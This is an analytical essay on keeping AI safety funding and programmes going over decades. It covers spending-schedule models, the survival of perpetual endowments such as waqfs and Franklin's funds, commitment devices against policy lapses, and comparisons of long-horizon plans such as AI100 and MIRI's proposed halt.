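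Research and influence together determine how prepared the funder is if AGI arrives in a given year. The chance of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness, so extra preparation helps little at first, then a great deal, then little again. The funder wants the schedule with the best chance of success averaged over all arrival dates, after a 2% annual discount for other catastrophes. For 2022 to 2030, Cook and Corlouer found that she should spend roughly these shares of her money each year:

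| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

(The two ranges are there because their text gives more than one figure.)

They estimated that funders were then spending at most 3% a year, so faster spending was better in every case. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best schedule raised the chance of success by 39% at medium difficulty with a 2030 median, but by only 1.6% in the hard case with a 2050 median. Both figures are lower bounds. The model gives funders who expect the hard case with a 2050 median little reason to hurry.

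Much of this comes from the S-shaped curve. A funder close to the steep part should spend quickly to reach it. If she is far below it and AI is a long way off, she may do better to let her money grow until she can afford to reach it. Cook and Corlouer's funder spends at a much higher rate when she has ten times as much money.

A higher discount rate also favours early spending. Slower growth of the fund favours later spending, though the best spending rate is still higher than funders' actual rate in 2022. Early spending is also better when influence fades or becomes expensive quickly and research can't replace it. Saving can be right even with a median timeline of 2030 if the problem is hard, the discount rate is only 0.5% and research can do most of what influence does.

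A warning shortly before AGI would also help. If the funder learned that AGI was a year away and could spend 20% of her money in that year, her chance of success would rise by 56%. The best rate of early spending would rise too, though one might expect a warning to favour saving.

Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is that it leaves out research by people the funder does not pay, such as most academics. This omission matters most for long timelines, because the timing of the funder's spending hardly matters if outsiders do enough of the work. The model also has no separate term for a fund losing its money or its purpose. Users must supply about forty inputs. These results use Cook's own, and he says he spent at least five minutes on each, and sometimes only five.

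Some of those inputs were soon out of date. Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion in the effective altruism community, but $17 billion of it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose fortune vanished a month later when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. In their model, halving the starting money cuts the chance of success by about 31%. Employees of AI companies have since become a large new source of donations, which is a reason to spend faster.

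AGI is also closer now. In October 2022, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was 2040, eighteen years away. Ord's twelve years falls between the first two columns of the table, which suggests spending between 12% and 30% a year at medium difficulty. This is a rough estimate because it leaves the other 2022 inputs unchanged.

### Whether a fund can last for centuries

AI safety needs money to last for decades, but the best-known dispute about patient philanthropy concerns much longer periods. Gwern thought Hanson's plan would fail because so few old endowments had survived. His examples were the temples of the Greco-Roman world, the Buddhist institutions of India and, above all, the Islamic trusts known as waqfs. He used an estimate that 99% of organisations cease to exist within a century, an annual rate of about 4.5%.

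*The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* (Kuran, 2001) describes waqfs, in which a founder gave property, usually land or buildings, to fund a particular service forever, such as a soup kitchen, a school or a lighthouse. At the end of the eighteenth century, the Ottoman Empire had about 20,000 waqfs, with a combined income equal to about a third of the state's revenue. Many founders wanted to protect their wealth as well as do good, since rulers often seized private property but were reluctant to seize waqfs, which were considered sacred.

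This protection often worked. In the 250 years before 1517, six of Egypt's Mamluk rulers tried to confiscate major waqfs but largely failed because judges resisted. The Ottoman sultan Mehmed II took hundreds of villages from waqfs in the 1470s, but his son gave them back.

Kuran thinks the system failed because it was too rigid. To prevent drift, the law required managers to follow the founder's instructions to the letter, and although many found ways around them, they could not openly adapt to a changing economy. This rigidity helped make waqfs look like a poor way to run a modern city by the nineteenth century, which made it easier for governments to take their property. Gwern saw a similar dilemma for any perpetual fund. If the charter is loose, people with other aims can capture the fund, and if it is strict, the fund may keep to its purpose after that purpose has become useless.

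The clearest figure is for "cash waqfs", which lent out money and spent the interest on charity. Kuran reports another historian's finding that only a fifth of them lasted more than a century, because their founders had fixed the interest rate they could charge. That implies a failure rate of about 1.6% a year. This rate may be too pessimistic for a modern index fund, which has no such restriction but can fail in other ways.

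Trammell replied that waqf closures were not independent events. If a region has a 0.5% chance each year of a conquest that wipes out its endowments, a waqf there has a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. If a billion-dollar waqf were split into a billion one-dollar waqfs and a conquest closed them all, an observer who treated them as independent cases would conclude that the chance of survival was less than one in a billion. Gwern answered that real waqfs had separate managers, purposes and endowments, and that correlation makes the estimate less certain but does not change the percentage that failed.

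Both points are sound. Correlated closures do not make the observed rate wrong on average, but thousands of closures caused by a few conquests provide little more evidence than the conquests themselves. The number of closed waqfs therefore cannot show that long survival is almost impossible. It doesn't support Trammell's 0.5% either. And if a donor's fund would be exposed to the same shocks, its risk is no lower because other funds would fail at the same time.

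Over thirty years, the disagreement is smaller but still important. At annual loss rates of 0.5%, 1.6% and 4.5%, the money has an 86%, 62% and 25% chance of surviving. For the donor with $2 million, assuming a 7% return and a 30% chance that AI has not arrived by then, the expected sums are $3.9 million, $2.8 million and $1.1 million. Waiting therefore gives a larger expected sum than giving now only at the two lower loss rates.

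A fund can also survive without growing much. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Philadelphia and Boston, to be invested for 200 years. Both funds lasted, but after inflation they grew only 35-fold and 76-fold, or about 2% a year, compared with 750,000-fold in the Founders Pledge example. The comparison is a little unfair, because Franklin had the cities spend part of the money after the first hundred years. Gwern gives a worse example, the estate of the American businessman Wellington Burt. Nobody seized it and the trustees paid out little, yet after nearly a century it had lost about three-quarters of its real value.

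### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

Founders Pledge launched the Patient Philanthropy Fund in November 2021 with about $1 million. It is a trust in the United Kingdom that holds a global index fund and plans to make large grants only at "an extraordinary time, need or opportunity". A five-person committee that includes Trammell decides on grants. The fund would broaden its investments at $10 million. It would become an independent charity at $100 million, or after ten years if it had at least $10 million by then.

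By its third anniversary, Founders Pledge's Patient Philanthropy Fund held $2.58 million, $1.97 million of it from donations and the rest from investment gains. Founders Pledge hoped to reach $10 million "within the next couple of years". The fund's web page gives a later figure of $3,249,320, about a third of that target.

The committee makes one small grant a year to stay in practice and build a track record. It gave $2,000 in 2022 for an account of nuclear security funding, $2,000 in 2023 to a fund for emerging risks run by the donor advisers Longview Philanthropy, and $2,600 in 2024 for British policy on AI and biotechnology. In September 2025 it gave $5,393 to METR, which measures how fast AI capabilities are improving. These grants keep people familiar with giving money away, and a fund that only invested could easily lose that familiarity. But the grants are too small to show how well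 the committee would spend millions at short notice.

By 2024 experts were predicting advanced AI sooner than they had when the patient fund opened, and Founders Pledge acknowledged that this was leading some donors to reconsider patient philanthropy. It suggested that donors who saw AI as urgent could hedge by giving to both the patient fund and its Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR) Fund, which spends money now. Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025) records $1.67 million in grants from the GCR Fund in 2025, about 300 times the patient fund's grant to METR.

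Hedging makes sense for a donor who is unsure when AI will arrive, but the patient fund's committee still has to decide when to spend. It would have to recognise an extraordinary time while it was happening, and early enough for grants to be useful. The whole fund would currently cover only about two years of the other fund's grants. If it grew at 7% a year without new donations, it would take more than sixteen years to reach $10 million, and Ord's median date for transformative AI would have passed by then.

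## Why commitments lapse, and the devices meant to hold them

A fund waiting for an extraordinary time can leave its money in shares for decades, but most safety programmes have staff to pay, so someone has to agree every few years to keep paying them. That agreement can lapse even if the work is going well and nobody has found a better use for the money.

### Plans that stop looking best

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can abandon a good plan without changing its goals or learning anything new. One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would rather nobody built houses there, but once people have, its best option is to pay for dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays. If it could rule out dams from the start and be believed, nobody would move in. Economists call this problem time inconsistency,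 meaning that the best plan to announce in advance is no longer the best one to follow when the time comes.

In the simplest version there are two periods. The government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, and people respond with decisions *x*₁ and *x*₂, which the functions *X*₁ and *X*₂ describe. The first decision depends partly on what people expect π₂ to be. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ takes *x*₁ as given, so it maximises the social good *S* by setting

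(∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*X*₂/∂π₂) + ∂*S*/∂π₂ = 0

A government that could commit itself in advance would add another term to the left-hand side, for the effect of π₂ on what people do in the first period:

(∂*X*₁/∂π₂) × [∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*X*₂/∂*x*₁)]

The two choices agree only if this term is zero, which means either that people ignore the future policy or that their early decisions don't matter.

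A safety funder might promise to pay for the careers of students who spend six years learning a technique that will matter only in 2040. Once they have trained, the funder may be able to do more good by spending the money elsewhere. Students who foresee this will study something else. Likewise, AI companies may build a dangerous system despite a regulator's warnings if they expect the regulator to relent once they have spent billions on it.

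Wiser leaders would not solve this problem. It arises in Kydland and Prescott's model even though the policymaker takes the entire future into account, and Stokey (2003) notes in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that it arises even when all households are identical.

Present bias, the habit of giving extra weight to the present, is a separate cause of lapses. Suppose a ministry counts this year's costs and benefits in full, but those of any later year at only 60%. A safety project would cost 10 next year and bring benefits of 15 some years after that. Today the project looks worth 0.6 × (15 − 10) = 3, so the ministry plans to pay for it. When next year comes, the cost counts in full and the project looks worth 0.6 × 15 − 10 = −1. Postponing it by a year again looks worth 3, so the ministry postpones it, and could keep doing so forever. For paying now to look as good as postponing,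 at least 10 of the 15 in benefits would have to arrive in the year of payment. If the ministry could not postpone, more than 2.5 arriving that year would be enough to make the project look worth paying for.

### Attention, elections and trust

Public interest in a problem tends to fade before anyone solves it. *Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes this as a five-stage cycle. At first, the problem worries experts but hardly anyone else. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people become enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. Next they learn how much a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the problem's causes. Interest then declines as some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about the problem and others get bored, and by then another problem is usually attracting attention. In the last stage, interest returns only in bursts, though on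 average the problem still gets more attention than it did before the public discovered it.

Downs thought public attention mostly faded from problems that hurt a minority, come from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and are no longer exciting. AI safety seems to fit, at least between incidents. A risk of extinction doesn't hurt anybody until the extinction happens, but attention might last longer if AI made half of all people permanently unemployable, which is one of Ord's examples of a transformative effect.

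Downs also claimed that institutions founded at the height of public concern "almost always persist". If so, that would be a good time to found a long-horizon programme. His example, a US anti-poverty agency called the Office of Economic Opportunity, was less than ten years old when he wrote, so its survival is little evidence that such institutions last for decades. Its programmes also had far less money than they needed to reduce poverty decisively.

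Jacobs (2011) argues in *Governing for the Long Term* that governments face three obstacles to long-term investment. Elections give politicians a reason to avoid paying for benefits that will come after they leave office, long-term effects are hard to predict, and organised groups would rather gain at someone else's expense than pay now for a later benefit.

*The Politics of When* (Jacobs 2008), a comparison of pension reforms, shows why electoral safety isn't enough to make governments invest for the long term. Margaret Thatcher had a large majority in a centralised system, while American presidents had to share power with both houses of Congress. Yet the United States made the expensive investment. Its 1977 reform cost contributors more than 0.4% of GDP a year for the first four years, to pay for later pensions. Thatcher's 1986 reform mostly cut the benefits of people who would retire much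 later. Jacobs thinks organised groups prefer to shift a long-term cost onto someone else, and agree to pay for a solution only when they can't.

If the pattern seen with pensions also holds for AI, companies will be more willing to pay for safety work when the law makes them liable for accidents than when the public bears the losses. But the effects of AI are much harder to predict than those of pensions, and even pension forecasts went wrong. The US Social Security tax increases passed in 1977 were meant to make further increases unnecessary until 2029, but Congress raised taxes again in 1983.

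Voters may also doubt that a promised benefit will ever come. *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2013) describes an experiment that asked Americans about a plan to raise taxes and trim pensions modestly now to avoid much larger changes later. Support was nearly 20% higher among participants told that the crisis would otherwise come in five years than among those told it would come in forty. The delay mattered only to people with little trust in government, and it mattered less when participants were assured that the reform would be easy to carry out. Hardly anyone seemed to object because they did not care about the future. If AI policy is similar, convincing voters that a safety programme will still exist in twenty years may matter more than convincing them that the risk is serious.

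### When a law is not enough

The argument over a law continues after it passes. Patashnik (2008), in *Reforms at Risk*, studied what happened to major American reforms after enactment. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, writes about the reforms he considers hardest to achieve, because they serve the general public and lack powerful supporters. Kamarck, who ran the Clinton administration's programme to reform the federal government, notes from experience in *Reinventing Reform* that reformers have often left by the time the results appear.

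According to Patashnik, reforms last when they break up the old network of officials and interest groups around a policy and give people reasons to defend the new arrangement. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, gave its beneficiaries strong reasons to defend it. Patashnik and Zelizer recount that President Johnson was confident older people would mobilise to protect their new benefits.

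AI safety has no group of voters to defend it, since the people it protects may never know they were in danger. Auditors and testing companies could defend it instead, because they would lose income if a government repealed a law requiring safety tests. But they would have the same reason to defend a useless test, so their support could keep a programme running even if it no longer made AI safer.

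### Departures, quiet years and missed dates

Founders can defend an institute's purpose, but they eventually leave. If five people start an institute and each has a 10% chance of leaving in any year, there is a 48% chance that at least one is still there after twenty years. Their successors may know the institute's rules without knowing the reasons for them, and they will choose the next successors. If each of four handovers has a 10% chance of putting someone with a different purpose in charge, the original purpose has a 66% chance of surviving all four.

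Success can also weaken support, because when a programme prevents accidents, its supporters have no dramatic events to cite. Suppose an observer initially considers three possibilities equally likely: AI poses no danger, AI is dangerous but the programme works, or AI is dangerous and the programme is useless. If the danger is real, the annual chance of a serious accident is 2% with a working programme and 10% with a useless one. If no accident happens, the observer's beliefs should change as follows.

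| What the observer believes | At the start | After 10 quiet years | After 30 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| There was never any danger | 33% | 46% | 63% |
| The danger is real and the programme works | 33% | 38% | 34% |
| The danger is real and the programme is useless | 33% | 16% | 3% |

As quiet years accumulate, an observer becomes almost sure that the programme is not failing, but also more inclined to think it was never necessary. More quiet years can't correct this second belief. The programme needs evidence that the danger is real, such as near misses or dangerous behaviour that its tests caught before release.

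Warnings that name a year make the problem worse. In his essay for Forethought, Ord points out that experts may mean the year as a median, but most people treat it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expects some of this in 2027 because of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others that was meant as an illustration but that many news outlets reported as a sharp prediction. Kokotajlo's own forecast for AI that matches top human experts peaks in 2028, but gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then and a 10% chance that it will take more than 25 years.

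As a safeguard, Ord proposes giving the whole range of dates and avoiding claims that would make the warnings look discredited if AI came late. This can improve a forecaster's reputation. Suppose a listener thinks two forecasts are equally likely to be right, one giving transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within five years and the other giving it 90%. If five years pass without it, the listener should think the first forecast eight times as likely to be right as the second.

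A range has drawbacks too. Ord worries that ministers will pick whichever date suits them, like a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that a nearby volcano will erupt next year. A range is also less alarming than a single date, and in Downs's account alarm leads governments to found new institutions. Still, Ord's advice seems right for a programme that has to last for decades and will need supporters long after the initial alarm has faded. Following it is only a partial defence, since the public may blame everyone who worries about AI for the predictions of a few.

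### Seven devices

An endowment lets a programme continue without asking anyone for money, which protects it from fading attention, elections and its donors' present bias. An endowed institute could also keep working if the public decided that warnings about AI had been foolish. However, funding a $1 million-a-year institute from a 4% return takes $25 million at the start. If transformative AI arrives in year five, most of that money will have gone unused. Staff who never have to persuade a donor that their work is useful may also drift into less useful work without anyone noticing.

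A statute keeps a programme going unless the legislature acts to end it, which helps when attention fades or a new government has other priorities. But Boston (2014) observes in *Governing for the Future* that even the most far-sighted leaders cannot bind their successors. A legislature can repeal the law, or leave it in place and cut the budget.

Kydland and Prescott suggested keeping rules simple, so that everyone can see when a government breaks them, and making them slow to change except in emergencies. They proposed, for example, that new rules on taxes, spending and money take effect only after two years. A similar delay would help the ministry with present bias. If it had to decide two years ahead whether to pay for the project, the cost would always be in the future, so the project would look worth 3. But the delay is only a rule, and a determined legislature could abolish it.

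A statute can also reserve money for a purpose. In the experiments reported in *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2015), Americans were more willing to pay for public investments when the taxes would go into a separate, dedicated account. Giving budget decisions to unelected, non-partisan officials did little to reassure them. The experiments measured what people said they would support, so they don't show that legislatures leave such accounts alone.

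A treaty without an end date stays in force when governments change, without needing renewal. It can also reduce time inconsistency between countries, since a state is more likely to stop a line of AI research if it expects its rivals to stay within the same limits for decades. Governments can still withdraw or cheat. They also lose a regular occasion to update the terms, and AI treaties need updating because a limit on computing power becomes weaker as developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of computing.

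Replenishment brings a programme back to its donors' attention on a schedule, whether or not the problem is in the news. Each donor can see what the others are paying, and they can all refuse to fund a programme that has drifted from its purpose. Every round also gives donors an opportunity to leave. A programme with a round every five years has to get through six in 30 years. Its chance of doing so is 74% if each round has a 95% chance of success, and 53% if each has a 90% chance.

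A scheduled review helps mainly after a programme loses its founders, because their successors have to work out what the programme is for and whether its methods still serve that purpose. The review may achieve nothing if managers choose their own reviewers. It can also give opponents a chance to attack the purpose itself, especially when public interest is low.

With a pre-set trigger, people agree in advance what they will do if a particular event occurs. A foundation might promise to spend its reserve when an AI system passes a certain test. Accepting the cost before it is due counters present bias, and others can plan around the promise if they believe it. The difficulty is agreeing that the event has happened. Ord's essay compares artificial general intelligence to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can see it clearly from below, but as they climb through thickening mist, they can't say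 exactly when they entered it. Those who would have to pay when the trigger is met have a strong reason to deny that it has been met.

A spend-down date limits drift by shortening the programme's life. Founders who spend everything within fifteen years can supervise much of the spending themselves and leave little for later trustees to divert. But the money may run out before the work is finished. Ord's forecast gives roughly a 30% chance that transformative AI will take more than thirty years, so even a thirty-year date could leave the field without a funder when it still needs one. Trustees may also postpone the date, particularly if their jobs depend on the programme continuing.

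### Firmness and learning

The main objection to these devices is that they can stop successors from correcting a bad plan as well as from abandoning a good one. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, notes that new institutions are hard to change once established. She adds that experts disagree about how AI will develop, which makes it difficult or impossible to forecast what governance it will need. Governments facing an unexpected change often turn to existing institutions because this is quicker than building new ones, so a badly designed body could end up with more responsibility in a crisis.

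How firmly a programme should keep to its plan depends on how well its rules separate learning from drift. Suppose a programme is worth 100 if it keeps to its original plan, and at some point its managers will propose one big change. The change is equally likely to be learning, which would raise the programme's value to 150, or drift, which would reduce it to zero.

| Rule for changing the plan | Average value |
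|---|---|
| Managers can make any change | 75 |
| Nobody can change anything | 100 |
| The rule allows 80% of learning and 20% of drift | 110 |
| The rule allows half of each | 87.5 |

With these numbers, allowing some changes is better than allowing none only if the rule lets through learning more than twice as often as drift. But learning could be worth much more in AI safety, because a programme could gain a great deal by changing its plan if Ord is right about how little early, detailed research is worth. If learning tripled the programme's value, complete freedom would be worth 150 on average, compared with 100 for complete rigidity and 170 for the rule that allows 80% of learning and 20% of drift.

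Such a rule could fix the purpose and leave the methods open. A charter could commit an institute to reducing the chance that AI kills or disempowers humanity, make that clause almost impossible to amend, and let the staff choose their research. Much of what they learn over thirty years will probably concern methods, such as which systems are dangerous and which tests work. The cash waqfs that lent at a fixed rate of interest show the risk of fixing the methods as well as the purpose.

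Firm rules can also respond to evidence. Kydland and Prescott point out that a policy can specify different actions for different observed circumstances. For instance, an institute could promise to close a line of research if that research fails a particular test by 2035. This works for evidence the founders can foresee, but evidence they can't foresee still requires somebody's judgement.

This approach is weak because drift can look like a change of method. A director who wants to build powerful AI can call it a way of making AI safe, and the trustees would have no grounds to object if the charter left all methods open. Founders could reduce this risk by prohibiting a few methods, but they would have to be confident that no later discovery would make those methods necessary.

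Leaving the methods open also brings back time inconsistency. A student deciding whether to spend six years on one safety technique gains little from a promise to support AI safety in general. She needs to know that funding for that technique will last long enough to make the training worthwhile. The funder could promise several years' notice before dropping a research area, even if that means paying for some work it no longer thinks best.

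Purpose and methods are hardest to separate in treaties, because countries may agree that AI should be safe and still disagree about what each must give up. A treaty that let every state choose its own methods would hardly bind any of them. The parties could agree on a fixed ban on certain systems and let a technical committee update which systems it covers, but each update could then become a new negotiation about the ban itself.

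## What organisations' own planning documents say about the long run

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), hosted by Stanford University since December 2014, has a fixed purpose and open methods. Every five years it recruits a panel of experts to assess how AI is developing and how it affects people. It covers AI as a whole, including safety. Its founder settled at the start who would pay for it, how often it would report and how its leaders would be replaced. Most plans for AI safety give few details about any of these.

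### A study designed to last a century

AI100 grew out of a one-year panel on the long-term future of AI, which the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz commissioned in 2008 as president of the field's main scientific society. In *Reflections and Framing*, Horvitz (2014) wrote that many of the panel's questions were too hard to address in a single setting. A hundred-year programme could return to them and build on its own archive.

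A Standing Committee with rotating members looks after the mission and recruits each Study Panel, which works for about a year, publishes a report and disbands. A Stanford professor serves as faculty director and runs the administration. This design doesn't require anyone to stay for decades, but it depends on there always being someone willing to recruit the next group.

The money came from Horvitz and his wife Mary, as Future Timeline (2014) reported. Horvitz (2016), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides, described the study as "Endowed to continue for as long as Stanford exists." Occasional work of this kind is cheap to endow. If a report cost $1 million and the fund earned 4% a year after inflation, about $4.6 million would pay for one every five years forever, starting five years from now. That is less than a fifth of what an institute would need in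 order to spend the same amount every year. (These are round numbers for illustration, not AI100's budget.)

Horvitz chose a university because he thought it would be the most stable host for the study. Russ Altman, the Stanford professor who guided the study at its launch, called it "a pretty good bet that Stanford will be around". That seems right, but a future administration could lose interest in the study and let it end. At Trammell's tentative loss rate of 0.5% a year, a programme has a 61% chance of lasting a century, compared with 13% at a loss rate of 2%.

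People connected with AI100, Stanford's 100-year study of artificial intelligence, have described its length differently. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to host 100-year-long Artificial Intelligence study* (2015) gives an end date of 2115. AI100's second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), mentions panels every five years for at least a hundred years. *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024), by Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, calls it a "perpetual series of studies".

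The founders planned an institution that would last a century, but they left each panel to look only as far ahead as it could. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) reports that the first panel was told to consider advances over the next 15 years. At the launch, Altman said it wasn't clear what artificial intelligence would mean in 30 to 70 years.

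At least one other group, the research organisation AIR, has chosen the same span. Its planned "AI Century Study" would collect data repeatedly from people across the United States to see how early exposure to AI relates to the course of their lives. This is harder to sustain than AI100 because a cohort study that stopped for three years could never collect the data it missed on participants at those ages, whereas an AI100 panel that met three years late could still assess the state of AI.

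### Whether AI100 has kept to its plan

The organisers had expected to spend several years choosing a topic and a panel, but the plan changed within months. Grosz, the committee's first chair, and Stone, who chaired the first panel, recall that the committee shortened the schedule because AI was entering daily life so quickly. The 17-member panel published its report on 1 September 2016. Because of the haste, the members came from fewer countries and disciplines than the committee wanted, and the report covered only North American cities. That focus also excluded military uses of AI.

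Since then the study has nearly kept to its five-year interval. The second report appeared on 16 September 2021, five years and two weeks after the first, and the third on 10 November 2026, five years and eight weeks after the second.

This record is good but short. A century at this pace means twenty reports, the last due in 2111, so seventeen remain. Laplace's rule, applied to three reports out of three, gives an 80% chance that the next one will appear and a 19% chance that all seventeen will. As with institutes, the rule's starting assumption is probably too pessimistic. But all three reports come from the easiest period, when AI was in the news and the founder was still active.

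Leadership has changed hands smoothly. Barbara Grosz of Harvard, Peter Stone of the University of Texas, Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon and Sheila McIlraith of Toronto have chaired the committee in turn. Three leaders overlapped in 2024, with Conitzer as chair, McIlraith as chair-elect and Stone as past chair. All three wrote that year's column with Horvitz, which suggests they could ask him what he had intended, but later chairs won't be able to. At the rate of three handovers in twelve years, there would be about 25 in a century. If each had a 1% chance of putting someone with a different purpose in charge, the original purpose would have a 78% chance of surviving them all, falling to 28% if the risk were 5% each time.

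The committee also acted on some of the first report's faults. It added members from the social sciences and humanities, and commissioned two workshops in 2019 to involve a wider range of scholars in the second study. In 2018, Grosz and Stone wrote that the committee expected later panels to take up military AI. The chair changed twice over the next eight years, but the third report did take up the subject, as Smith (2026) records in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*.

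Correcting its own judgements is a harder test for the study. Horvitz's founding memo listed loss of control over AI among the topics to study, including the possibility of an "intelligence explosion". The first panel concentrated on specialised systems and gave little weight to views it considered extreme. In 2018 its chair and Grosz still described general-purpose AI as science fiction. Smith reports that by 2026 the third panel had concluded that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026) describes how the third panel's chair, the Oxford professor Michael Wooldridge, returned to the 2021 panel's predictions at a Stanford seminar to discuss why insiders had underestimated how far AI would advance.

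Repeating questions makes this kind of correction easier. Stone told Brown University (2021) that he expected later panels to re-evaluate the questions the second panel had answered. The third panel answered twelve such standing questions. The first report was organised around eight areas of city life instead, so the closest comparisons go back only to 2021.

The change of view about general-purpose AI counts as learning under the definitions used earlier, because Horvitz had already asked about it in the founding memo. But the memo's purpose is so broad that almost any study of AI would fit. Horvitz expected the harm from delays in using beneficial AI to outweigh the concerns some people had raised, and he thought studies might calm fears about loss of control by showing that such a loss was infeasible. A future committee could spend thirty years on AI in hospitals without breaking its mandate.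 Donors who cared mainly about extinction would see that as drift, but they could not point to a clause that forbade it.

AI also changes a lot in five years. The third panel warned, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it" (quoted in Constantin, *Stanford AI100 report*, 2026). AI100 had already addressed part of this problem by starting the AI Index, a yearly collection of data on AI first published in December 2017. The index is now a separate initiative at Stanford, and Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) is its ninth edition. Even so, if transformative AI arrives on Ord's median date of 2038, AI100 will have published only two more reports by then, in 2031 and 2036.

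### Plans that follow AI's abilities

Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, divided AI safety work into three stages in his 2024 essay *The Checklist*, according to what the best AI systems can do. In the first, AI cannot yet replace people in every job that can be done remotely, and developers learn to control and align the systems that will come next. In the second, AI reaches roughly that level and does much of the remaining safety research under human supervision. In the third, AI is far better than people at most things, and Bowman expects human safety researchers to have little left to do. He matched the stages to the safety levels in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

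The tasks in a plan like this are the same whether the second stage comes in 2028 or 2045, so people can follow it without a forecast. Bowman did assume, however, that if AI of this kind is possible, it will probably arrive this decade.

In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah and his colleagues consider AI up to the level of the most skilled human professionals. They think such AI could plausibly exist by 2030 but are uncertain, so they look for safety measures that developers could put in place quickly if necessary. They leave more speculative risks for later, when there may be better evidence.

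Postponing the speculative risks fits Ord's argument about nearsightedness. How risky this is depends on how much warning researchers get. Shah and his colleagues assume that AI abilities will improve fairly smoothly as developers put more into training, which gives researchers a chance to study each problem in a weaker system first. They also recognise that AI might speed up AI research. Progress could then still be smooth relative to the effort put in, but several years' worth of it could happen in a few months.

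### Annual plans and research agendas

The Center on Long-Term Risk studies how AI might cause suffering on a very large scale. The group, for which Cook and Corlouer built their model of spending over decades, plans its own work a year at a time. *2021 Plans & 2020 Review* is typical of its yearly documents, in which staff tell donors what they have done and what they intend to do next. Donations fund its work, so the yearly plan is partly a request for money.

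The group began in 2013 under another name and has kept its concern with preventing suffering through many yearly plans. One-year plans can add up to a long programme if the people writing them keep the same aim and donors keep paying.

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body called the AI Safety Institute until that year, published a research agenda. It sets out work on dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that escapes human control, and on ways to prevent them. The agenda shows what the institute's staff think is most important, but it cannot bind ministers, who decide whether the institute has a budget.

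The Singapore Consensus has even less control over funding. Scientists from many countries produced the first edition in 2025, and a second followed in 2026. The first edition grouped research priorities into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems once they are in use. A shared list could help funders in different countries coordinate. But no single organisation has to carry it out, so if a priority goes unfunded for ten years, no one in particular is at fault.

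A programme named for a distant date may be funded for only a few years. In 2022 Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation, launched a fellowship programme called AI2050 with $125 million from Eric and Wendy Schmidt, to be spent over five years. That is less than a fifth of the time to 2050. The funding could be renewed, but a researcher choosing a twenty-year project at the launch could count on only the first five years.

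### A halt with no end date

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) works to prevent human extinction from AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI set out a research agenda on how governments could respond to this risk. They compare four courses the world might take and prefer one in which countries first build an "off switch" (the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development) and then use it. Governments could then agree to halt work on the most advanced AI everywhere.

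States would have to know where the advanced AI chips are, monitor what people use them for and be able to shut down the ones in large data centres. They would need inspectors whom rival governments trusted and a way to deal with countries that refused to join. They might also have to restrict research that makes dangerous AI cheaper to build. Building this off switch would not commit governments to using it, so a government could support building it while still doubting that it should be used.

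Barnett and Scher's proposed halt would last until developers could proceed safely, with no fixed end date. The draft treaty on artificial superintelligence that MIRI researchers published later in 2025 would require much the same mechanisms.

The inspections needed to enforce a halt would also have to improve over time. If the computing power needed to build a dangerous system halved every two years, about a thousandth of the original amount would be enough after twenty years, and inspectors would have to find far smaller facilities than at the start. Restricting research could slow this down, but only while governments enforced the restrictions. A halt is therefore the most demanding of these plans. It might not survive a year without inspections, whereas AI100 could miss a report and recover.

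### Dates and stages

| Plan | How far ahead | Who pays | Review | What would change it | Who succeeds the founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI100 | A century or more | An endowment | Every five years | Each panel's findings, and criticism of its report | A rotating committee |
| *The Checklist* | Until AI is far beyond human level | Bowman's employer, Anthropic | No set date | AI reaching the next stage | Not covered |
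| Google DeepMind's approach | Up to AI that matches top professionals | Google | No set date | New evidence about risks | Not covered |
| Center on Long-Term Risk's plans | One year | Donors | Yearly | Results and funding | Staff changes as they happen |
| AI Security Institute's agenda | No set date | UK government | No set date | New evidence about risks | Not covered |
| Singapore Consensus | No set date | No budget of its own | New edition in 2026 | New research | Not covered |
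| MIRI's proposed halt | Until AI can be built safely | Governments | No set date | Confidence that AI is safe | Future governments |

Only AI100 and MIRI's proposal clearly call for activity more than five years from now, and only AI100 has money set aside for it. *The Checklist* and Google DeepMind's approach could still apply in 2040, but neither includes arrangements for keeping a team together until then.

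Planning by stage is better than planning by date for deciding what to do. A team that had scheduled its work for AI arriving in 2040 would be in trouble if it arrived in 2029, while a team following Bowman's stages would know which tasks to finish first. Planning by stage helps much less in deciding when to start, because tasks with long lead times still require a forecast. If a task takes four years and has to be done before the second stage, someone must estimate the chance that the second stage is less than four years away.

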